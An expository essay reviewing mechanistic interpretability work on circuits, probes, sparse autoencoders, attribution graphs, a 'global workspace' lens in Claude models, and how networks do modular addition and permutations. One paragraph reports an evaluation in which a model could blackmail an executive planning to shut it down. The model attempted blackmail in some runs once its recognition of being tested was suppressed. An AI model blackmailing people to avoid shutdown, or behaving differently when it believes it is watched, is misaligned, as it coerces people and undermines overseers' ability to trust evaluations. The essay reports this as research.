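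Congruity gave encouraging results in a test on known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four hand-written algorithms sorted the list first, and two counted instead. Each algorithm had 100 implementations with various architectures. Congruity was high between implementations of the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

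On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 when compared with each other, but 0.73 and 0.92 when compared within their own families. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. The result is weaker evidence than the first test because the altered copies relied on published circuits. If those circuits leave out something important, changing the "irrelevant" parts may also change the algorithm.

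A score between 0 and 1 is also hard to interpret. GPT-2 scored 0.48 when the paper compared its prediction of ordinary text with its ability to name parts of speech. That is higher than the average for two ways of sorting the same list, but it would be strange to conclude that the language tasks share more of their algorithm than the sorting methods do. Scores from different tasks probably aren't comparable.

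### The cost of looking

Testing every circuit soon becomes impossible. The graph that Bayat Makou and colleagues used for Pythia-410m has 80,581 connections, so there are 2^80,581 possible sets of connections, a number with more than 24,000 digits. A clever method might avoid checking most of them, though such methods also have limits.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many questions about circuits in MLPs are intractable, including several versions of the search for the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output. Every known method for solving such problems can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Many of the problems stay hard even if an approximate answer is enough.

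These proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. But the proofs mean that no fast search is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network, and a researcher who finds one circuit usually has no practical way to show that it is the only one.

Some less ambitious questions can be answered efficiently. For example, Adolfi and colleagues show that we can efficiently find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which works and contains at least one part whose removal breaks it. If we remove a network's 1,000 neurons one by one, in any order, the network works at the start and doesn't work at the end, so at some point removing a single neuron must break it. We can find such a neuron in about ten tests with a binary search. The circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal, but it may still contain hundreds of unnecessary neurons, and a different order may lead to a different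 circuit.

### What would count as a discovery?

Whether this matters depends on what an explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a realist view in which networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. They want an explanation to refer to real causes inside the network, to be open to refutation, and to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its output. A realist could accept "OR and not AND" as a discovery about the XOR network because it correctly predicts what follows from every combination of the two neurons' values.

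Equivalent descriptions, redundant routes and different levels of detail don't seriously threaten this view. The network with neurons A and B contains two routes, for example, and a realist can report both. Choosing a level of detail is harder. The description that best matches the network's intermediate steps is a full copy of the network, which explains nothing. Realists therefore have to give up some accuracy for simplicity, and the network doesn't determine how much. They could answer that the network contains several explanations, but then they shouldn't call any one of them "the explanation inside the network".

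In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) draw on the philosophy of biology. They argue that explaining an AI system piece by piece doesn't show how it works as a whole, and that researchers should coordinate several strategies for discovery, as life scientists do. On this mechanist view, a discovery would identify the parts, what each part does and how their organisation produces the behaviour, with different kinds of evidence supporting the same account. A single high score would count for little. The study of curve detectors in InceptionV1 comes close to such a discovery, since its evidence included images, weights and a rebuilt version of the mechanism.

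Biologists can usually rely on parts with clear boundaries, such as cells and organs, but there may be several equally good ways to divide a neural network into parts. Combining methods helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. Jonas and Kording combined several methods on the MOS 6502 chip and still couldn't explain how it worked.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that the search for mechanisms is worth the effort. They argue that complex systems such as brains and large AI models can't be reduced to a description short enough for a person to grasp, and that years of work have produced little of practical use. They prefer to start from patterns across many neurons and work down only where necessary. Their argument applies even if there is only one right explanation, because an explanation with a billion steps would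 still be useless to them. A short account that reliably predicted what a large model does would presumably impress them.

Their case is stronger against the hope of understanding an entire model than against narrower claims, because a system too complicated to describe in full can still do one particular thing in a simple way. Starting from large patterns doesn't avoid the problem either. Someone who finds that a direction across thousands of neurons correlates with honesty, for example, still has to show that the model uses it.

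Pragmatists care less about whether an explanation is unique. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that an explanation answers a why-question, which includes a contrast that depends on who is asking. To explain why GPT-2 wrote "Mary" rather than "John", a researcher would cite the heads that distinguish the two names. To explain why it wrote "Mary" rather than "the", the researcher would also cite whatever makes the model predict a name. Two researchers could therefore report different circuits for the same sentence and both be right.

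In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes moving away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards problems where it can measure progress, using the simplest method that works. By that standard, a finding is worthwhile if it helps people predict or control a model better than simpler methods do. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that prediction and control may be enough, in which case each of the 85 perfect circuits would be usable.

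However, explanations that work equally well now can fail in different situations later. Suppose a company wants to stop a network from copying x and relies on the circuit {A}, which predicts every ordinary output and is simpler than {A, B}. The company sets A to 0, but the network still copies x through B. A pragmatist can reply that {A} has now failed a test of control and should be dropped. That is true, but the company would have run that test beforehand only if someone had wondered whether there was a second route.

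## When is a feature something the network uses?

A report of a circuit usually includes labels for its parts, such as a head that carries "the position of the repeated name". The label can be wrong even if the part belongs in the circuit. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, drew on the philosophy of cognitive science for three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

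- *Information:* the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use:* the system uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation:* the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property on some input.

One of her examples is BERT with extra training to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher explains that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation assumes that some part of BERT represents parts of speech.

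A probe might be able to tell nouns from verbs using BERT's activations even if BERT doesn't use that distinction. The probe might have only memorised which words are usually nouns and which are usually verbs, so the information may be missing from the activations. Or BERT may carry the information without using it, in which case replacing a word's "verb" activations with "noun" ones would not change BERT's judgements about grammar.

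The misrepresentation condition fails if the researcher says the part represents whatever activates it. "Waltzes" is then one more thing the part represents, so activating on it can't count as a mistake. The worn adding machine raised the same problem. To support the explanation, the researcher needs to fix the part's label in advance, and should then check whether BERT accepts the sentence once the part is set to "noun".

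Harding calls her conditions building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out one of her conditions, misrepresentation, on the grounds that representing or misrepresenting something explains nothing by itself. Asking what would count as an error is still useful, because it stops a researcher from adjusting the label to fit each new activation.

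### Probes and top examples

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They gave each word a fixed random label ("waltzes" might always be category 17) and trained probes to predict the labels from the network's activations. The labels played no part in the network's training, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the label for each word.

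On one layer of ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random labels with 71.2%. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Its high score on random labels suggests that it could have got most of its part-of-speech score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang recommend reporting the gap between the two tasks, which is 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. A large gap is better evidence that the layer contains information about parts of speech, but it isn't evidence that the network uses that information.

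Researchers also label a part by reading the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for individual BERT neurons with several collections of text. A neuron's top sentences could share an obvious theme in one collection and a different theme in another. Each collection covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences, so the top sentences can easily share a theme that has little to do with the neuron's role. A researcher who used only one collection would have had no sign that a convincing label was wrong.

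### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for features with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) instead. It relies on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each its own direction, with only a few active at once. (This presupposes that features are linear.) The SAE is a small network with a large layer of units in the middle:

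z = f(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations, z holds the values of the SAE's units, and f is a function such as ReLU that sets most of them to 0. Each column of W_dec is one unit's direction, and together these directions form the *dictionary*. The reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions of the active units, each multiplied by its value. Training minimises the loss

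L = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(sum of the unit values)

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity, so that only a few units are active for each x. A larger λ gives fewer active units and a worse reconstruction.

This loss doesn't measure how later layers use the activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that is 1 for anything red and one that is 1 for anything square, and later layers read them separately. The inputs are a red circle (1, 0), a blue square (0, 1) and a red square (1, 1). A dictionary with one direction for "red" and one for "square" reconstructs all three perfectly, and the unit values add up to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Adding a third direction for "red square", (1, 1)/√2, lets one unit reconstruct the red square with a value of √2, so the total falls to 3.41, still with no error. Training therefore favors the larger dictionary. The new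 unit has a clear label, but the network has no variable for "red square", and the "red" unit now outputs 0 on red squares.

The features a network appears to have depend partly on the dictionary size the analyst chooses for a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Leask and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in real models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they tested whether an SAE's units are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. When they added units from a larger SAE to a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the first one's directions, and it split many of them into parts. For example, a unit for Einstein broke down into directions related to scientists, Germany and famous people.

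The features an SAE finds also depend on its random initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in this respect. With about 131,000 units on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Perhaps the model has far more features than any of these dictionaries can hold, so each run finds a different selection. The units would then be real but the dictionary incomplete. This would be hard to distinguish from the red-square case, in which several dictionaries reconstruct the same activations. Paulo and Belrose prefer to treat an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a full list of what the model uses.

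### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. The SAEs for trained and random models had similar automated scores for how well people could understand their units, and similar results on the usual measures of reconstruction. This can happen because a random network's activations still carry information about the current word, and a unit that responds to a single word is easy to label. A trained model may also have more abstract features, but an average score would miss them, so a high average isn't evidence that they exist.

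In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time, and tested whether four sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs could recover them. A direction counted as recovered if its cosine similarity to the nearest SAE unit was above 0.8. When all the directions were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible. With a more realistic mix of common and rare directions, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

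The true features of a language model are unknown, so the team compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with versions that had been prevented from learning some of their parts. One version kept its dictionary directions fixed at random values. Another fixed the random weights that decide which inputs activate each unit. A "soft-frozen" version could move its directions only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. The paper's summary scores are:

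| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | Versions with restricted parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of the units (automated score) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding concepts with a few units | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores show that doing well on these measures is poor evidence that the ordinary dictionaries are right, though they don't show that the dictionaries are wrong. The comparison is also weakened by the fact that every restricted version still learns something, and the soft-frozen one learns more than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. A soft-frozen unit can therefore move substantially towards a real feature.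 Because the soft-frozen version's success doesn't prove that random directions are enough, the version with a completely fixed dictionary is the cleaner control.

### Does steering settle the matter?

Defenders of SAEs reply that intervening on a unit also changes the model's behavior in the way the unit's label predicts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues found a unit in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. A label based only on a coincidence in the examples would be unlikely to predict that effect. However, that value is far outside the normal range, so the result is better evidence of what the unit can do than of how the model ordinarily uses it.

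Removing units comes closer to testing whether the network uses a feature. Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On balanced biographies it was right only 62% of the time, because it had mostly learned gender. Accuracy rose to 88% after they removed units that a person had judged irrelevant to the profession, while removing random units had no such effect. The classifier had therefore been using information that the judged units carried.

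But the red-square network shows that even this doesn't make the units the network's own variables. Adding to the "red square" direction would make the network respond as if it saw something red and something square, just as the label predicts. Removing it would harm the response to red squares. Both tests succeed because the direction overlaps with two variables the network uses, red and square. To detect the mistake, we would have to change red alone and see that the response to "square" stays the same. The causal-editing scores above warrant the same caution, since SAEs with restricted parts did as well as ordinary ones.

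### Replacement models

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built whole circuits out of such units. They used a *replacement model*, in which sparse units replace the MLPs. The units come from a *cross-layer transcoder*, and each one reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE is trained to reconstruct a layer's activations.

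For a single prompt, they then:

1. Replaced the MLPs with the transcoder's units, and fixed the attention patterns at the values they had in the original run.
2. Added an error term at each point to make up for whatever the transcoder got wrong.
3. Calculated how much each active unit contributed to each later unit and to the output. With attention fixed, these contributions are simple products of activations and weights.
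4. Removed the weak contributions and drew the rest as an *attribution graph*.

For one 18-layer model, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original about half the time when run without error terms. Adding error terms makes the two match exactly on the chosen prompt, but it would do the same for a random dictionary, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right.

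Even a transcoder that needs no error terms could use a different mechanism from the network's. Suppose a network computes a = x in one layer and b = 3a in the next, then outputs b. A transcoder unit can read x and write both values directly, a = x and b = 3x. The outputs agree on every input. But if x is 1 and we set a to 0, the network outputs 0 and the transcoder outputs 3. The transcoder's attribution graph would show an arrow directly from x to b, leaving out the network's step through a. Researchers who use *parameter decomposition*, which splits up the weights instead of the activations, hope to avoid this mismatch.

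The team at Anthropic therefore tested its graphs by intervening on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had units for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they replaced the activity of those units with that of units for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than the graph that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, but it doesn't test the hundreds of other arrows a graph may contain.

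### A global workspace in Claude?

Gurnee and colleagues made a much broader claim about use in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. They argue that Claude models keep a small set of representations that the models can report, control and reason with, separate from a much larger amount of automatic processing. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many specialised processes can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the human counterpart as activity that we can put into words, control and use for deliberate reasoning. The researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences.

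Their tool, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, looks for directions that would make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer they calculated

J = average of (change in the final activations ÷ tiny change in this layer's activations)

J is averaged over 1,000 prompts, and the final activations can belong to the same token or any later one. Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final activations into logits gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Averaging picks out directions that make the model more likely to say a word in general, rather than in one sentence. The lens isn't trained on labels, so it can't memorise answers as a probe can.

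When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in its middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. This is evidence that those layers contain the information. To test whether the model uses it, the team measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained, then swapped the two amounts without changing anything else. The answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

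For these questions, there is strong evidence that the network uses the directions for the middle steps. Exchanging the middle steps took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, by about 17% of its depth at the median. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction simply contains some of the direction for "8". The team also built a second set of directions for the middle steps without using the lens, and split each one into the part that the lens directions could account for and the rest. The first part held only 10–15% of the variance, but exchanging it changed the answer 61% of the time. Exchanging the rest changed the answer 28% of the time, and only 6% when the team stopped it from affecting the lens directions later in the network.

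The same information can also be present without being used. The team showed the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then said French when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, although "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often as before. *Representation in large language models* objects to Harding's conditions because they depend on the task. That dependence looks like an advantage here, because any single answer to whether the model uses this direction would be wrong for at least one of the tasks.

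The evidence for automatic processing is incomplete, though, because the language exchange covered only the tokens of the question. A model continuing the passage could still have read the language from the passage itself. In a similar test, where the model had to break lines at the right length, the exchange covered every position, but the lens showed no numbers during that task, so there was little to exchange. Removing the ten most active lens directions at each position provides broader evidence. It brought accuracy on questions with a middle step close to zero at the highest setting, while scores on multiple-choice questions and judgements of grammar hardly changed.

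Calling the result a workspace takes more interpretation. The team says that we could define a model's automatic tasks as those that don't need the lens directions. It would then be true by definition that automatic tasks bypass the workspace. The directions' advantage in reporting a thought is also partly built in, because the lens selects directions that make the model output words. The directions also don't mark off a separate region of the activations. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the directions together can cover the whole space, and what counts as inside the workspace depends on how many of them an activation may combine. The team usually allowed up to 25.

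Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond, and their replies appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), a group that includes two of the neuroscientists who developed the global workspace theory of the brain, consider the finding a landmark. But they point out that the model lacks the recurrent activity that sustains a workspace in the brain, and they wanted clearer evidence that ideas enter the model's workspace all at once or not at all. Later experiments with ambiguous inputs provided some of that evidence. Four other commentators, who study AI consciousness and welfare, call the case for a global workspace inconclusive.

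In his commentary, Neel Nanda accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate results but offers no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain. His team repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. The multilingual tests worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the team made mistakes or because the model is weaker. On questions that require an intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are closely related. The strongest result from Claude still lacks clear confirmation in another model.

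Researchers have paid less attention to whether a feature can misrepresent something than to whether the network uses it. The exchanges mostly start from a correct answer and produce a different one. A direct test of misrepresentation would start from questions the model gets wrong, check whether the lens shows a wrong intermediate step, and see whether replacing it with the right step corrects the answer.

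This matters most when researchers use the lens to find what a model represents as true but does not state. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had the opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words, it did so in 13 of 180. They conclude that recognising the test had made the model less likely to attempt blackmail. Nanda thinks there is probably some real effect, but notes that the intervention may also have worked by keeping those words out of the model's written reasoning, which would have changed what it wrote next.

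## What has decided between rival accounts of how networks do arithmetic?

Arithmetic is a good test for claims about algorithms because people know several ways to do it and can check every answer. The best-studied task is *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). Several accounts of how small networks do this fit the networks' outputs well, so researchers have had to look for evidence about the steps between input and output.

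### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

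Their account is that the network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. It then combines the two angles using identities such as

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and gives each candidate answer c the score

score(c) = Σ α_k·cos(w_k(a+b−c))

The sum runs over the frequencies the network uses, and α_k is the weight it gives to each. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this method with a slide rule, which adds numbers as lengths along a line.

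A small case shows why a network would use several frequencies. Take 5 + 4 = 2 (mod 7), with both weights equal to 1:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency raises the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Modulo 113, one frequency would give a lead of only 0.0015.

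Nanda and colleagues offered four kinds of evidence:

- *Weights.* The weights that represent the input numbers had substantial components at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five, accounted for nearly all of the map from neurons to scores.
- *Activations.* Along those directions, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained 93–98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance.
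- *Scores.* The formula explained 95% of the variance in the scores. Using it in place of the real scores lowered the error on unseen pairs, so the missing 5% probably wasn't helping.
- *Ablation.* Removing any of the five frequencies sharply increased the error, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

The account also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network performed with only the five frequencies, and how badly it performed on its training pairs without them. Both measures changed gradually from about pass 1,400, long before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The training penalty on large weights later removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes another account, by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient general one. This account correctly predicted that a network could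 later lose its general solution ("ungrokking"). That result supports the existence of two mechanisms more than it supports the details of either.

The evidence about how the network combines the two numbers was weaker. Finding cos(w(a+b)) in the neurons' activations shows that the network has computed it by that point, but several calculations could have produced it.

### The Clock and the Pizza

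Two networks can represent numbers as the same kind of circle and still combine them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gave both numbers equal weight whatever they were. Both solved the task, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that only the first used the angle-adding method, which they called the *Clock*, and they named the other method the *Pizza*.

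The Clock adds the two angles, so the result stays on the circle. The Pizza averages the two points, which puts the result inside the circle:

average = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The direction of this point carries half the angle of the sum. The network can double the angle using absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. With one frequency, the scores are:

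Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza less reliable when the two numbers lie far apart on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 3 + 5 and 1 + 7 both equal 8. The Clock gives 8 a score of 1 for both sums. The Pizza gives it 0.87 for 3 + 5, but for 1 + 7 it gives every candidate 0, because 1 and 7 are opposite each other and their average is the centre of the circle.

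A Pizza network can compensate by using several circles, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. The other network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

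They turned these differences into two tests:

- *Gradient symmetry* compares how the score responds to a small change in the representation of a and to the same change in that of b. A method that adds the two before doing anything else must respond equally to both. A method that multiplies them generally doesn't: raising x by a little changes xy in proportion to y, while raising y changes it in proportion to x. The constant-attention network scored 99.4% and the ordinary one 33.4%.
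- *Distance irrelevance* measures how much the right answer's score still varies among pairs with the same a − b, relative to its variation overall. A low value means that the score depends mostly on a − b, as in the Pizza. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

These tests were more informative than the overall fit. With one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, but the Clock formula still explained 75%. Without a rival formula, 75% might have seemed a fairly good fit. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the Clock formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial scores generated by a perfect Pizza, and vice versa. By that standard, the 95% that Nanda and colleagues found is too high for a pure Pizza.

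In the same paper, every network that added modulo 31 had a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, so trained networks clearly can have Clock-like scores. But many networks may use neither method. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers, and 6–12% of their deeper ones, passed their strict test for circular representations.

### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two kinds of network don't really use different methods. They examined one trained model of each kind, both published by Zhong and colleagues, and looked at the neurons' values just before the ReLU. If the Clock network had already added the angles, these values should have traced a circle. In both networks they filled a disc, as expected if both use the Pizza method.

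They describe a typical neuron's input as

cos(wa + φ1) + cos(wb + φ2)

where φ1 and φ2 are fixed shifts, or *phases*, that differ from neuron to neuron. This formula only adds a term for a to a term for b, so the network has not yet multiplied anything. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that such neurons are enough. If the phases are random and independent, and each neuron's weight on candidate c is cos(wc + φ1 + φ2), the network's chance of answering correctly approaches 1 as it gets more neurons.

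Averaging over the phases shows how these neurons can produce either formula. The average contribution of a neuron to the score of c is:

| Phases | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| φ1 and φ2 independent | 0.135 · cos(w(a+b−c)) |
| φ1 = φ2 | 0.212 · \|cos(w(a−b)/2)\| · cos(w(a+b−c)) |

The top row is the Clock's formula and the bottom row is the Pizza's. A network can therefore score like a Clock without adding any angles before its neurons, and the two tests may mostly measure how closely the phases agree. Consistent with this, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with no attention could score like Clocks on both tests, provided they received the two numbers' representations side by side rather than added together.

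But their claim that the Clock doesn't occur in practice goes too far. Gradient symmetry still separated their constant-attention networks from their ordinary ones fairly well, with some overlap. They also found neurons in the ordinary networks whose inputs contained a term that depends on the sum of the two numbers, so attention had already done some of the multiplying. An ordinary transformer seems to do a little of the Clock's multiplying in its attention layer and most of the rest in its neurons.

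McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a more abstract algorithm that would cover all these networks. They base it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A network that adds modulo a prime such as 113 can't split the problem exactly like this. Instead, they say, each frequency picks out a set of numbers close together on its circle, and the answer is the number all the sets share.

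The mod 7 table fits this description too. Frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6. Only 2 is in both sets. Adding angles and intersecting sets are two ways to describe the same scores.

McCracken and colleagues support their account with predictions. The number of frequencies should grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did in every architecture they tried. Modulo 66, where exact remainders are possible, networks tended to use the frequencies that give them. But the part of the theory about sets is hard to refute, because the definition of an approximate set is so broad that, as they say, every sinusoidal neuron satisfies it.

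They compare their algorithm to a search procedure that a programmer could write with either a list or a queue. In an appendix, they place it at Marr's top, computational level. If it belongs there, it doesn't conflict with the claim that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms, because that claim is about Marr's middle, algorithmic level.

Whether an intervention distinguishes a Clock from a Pizza can depend on the level of description at which we compare them. Suppose we copy the network's combined representation of 1 + 7 on the 12-hour face into a run on 3 + 5. In a Clock this changes nothing, because both sums are 8. In a Pizza with one circle, the score of 8 falls from 0.87 to 0. With several circles the total would fall by less, and 8 might still win. If we compare only the winning answers, the swap may not distinguish the methods, much as the two readings of the XOR network could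 not be told apart from its thresholded output. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* argues that defining "same algorithm" without specifying a level of description leads to pathological results, and so compares interpretations only at a chosen level.

### Composing permutations

Modular addition is one example of a *group*, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. Another is S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes a typical task, in which a network trains on 40% of the 14,400 pairs of rearrangements and must predict the result for the other 8,640.

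Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the angle-adding account to groups in general in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). In their account, the network turns each element g into a matrix ρ(g), called a *representation*, and multiplies the matrices. The score of candidate c is

score(c) = trace(ρ(a)·ρ(b)·ρ(c)⁻¹)

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the earlier formula is a special case.

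They argued that different networks learn the same kind of algorithm but may use different representations. For example, one of their networks for addition modulo 113 used the frequencies 16, 30 and 56, and another used 43, 49, 52 and 53. The formula explained 95–98% of the variance in the addition networks' scores, but only 59% for one S5 network.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues studied permutation networks trained in the same way and reached a different conclusion. They argued that the networks use *cosets*, which are equal-sized classes of elements defined by a subgroup. For example, the 24 permutations that move an object from position 1 to position 3 form a coset. If b moves an object from 1 to 3 and a moves it from 3 to 5, then b followed by a moves it from 1 to 5, whatever else the two permutations do. A network can combine such facts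 until only one permutation fits, without multiplying matrices.

Much of the evidence for the matrix account fits the coset account equally well. The permutations that move an object from position 1 to position 3 form a coset, and whether a permutation belongs to it is one entry in that permutation's five-by-five table of 0s and 1s. All the entries can be built from a constant and the "standard" representation of S5, one of the two that Chughtai and colleagues found in their S5 network. The other, "sign", records whether a permutation is even or odd, and the even and odd permutations are also cosets. Weights that recorded only cosets would therefore look like weights that stored these representations. Representations explained 99.9% of the variance in that network's input weights, but this figure doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

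Ablation would not have revealed the problem either, because keeping only the part of the S5 network's scores that came from the two representations reduced its error on unseen pairs from about 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻¹¹. As with the Pizza, researchers needed a rival account to see how little some of the evidence had ruled out. McCracken and colleagues take the coset result to refute the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal. But cosets alone can't explain modular addition with a prime modulus, because a group of prime size has no useful subgroups, so they introduced approximate cosets.

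Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, combined parts of both accounts. They found that the networks' weights contain finite sets of vectors, called *ρ-sets*, and that each matrix of a representation permutes the vectors within a set. For S5, five such vectors can stand for the five objects. The permutations whose matrices take vector 1 to vector 3 then form a coset, so a condition stated in terms of a representation also defines a coset.

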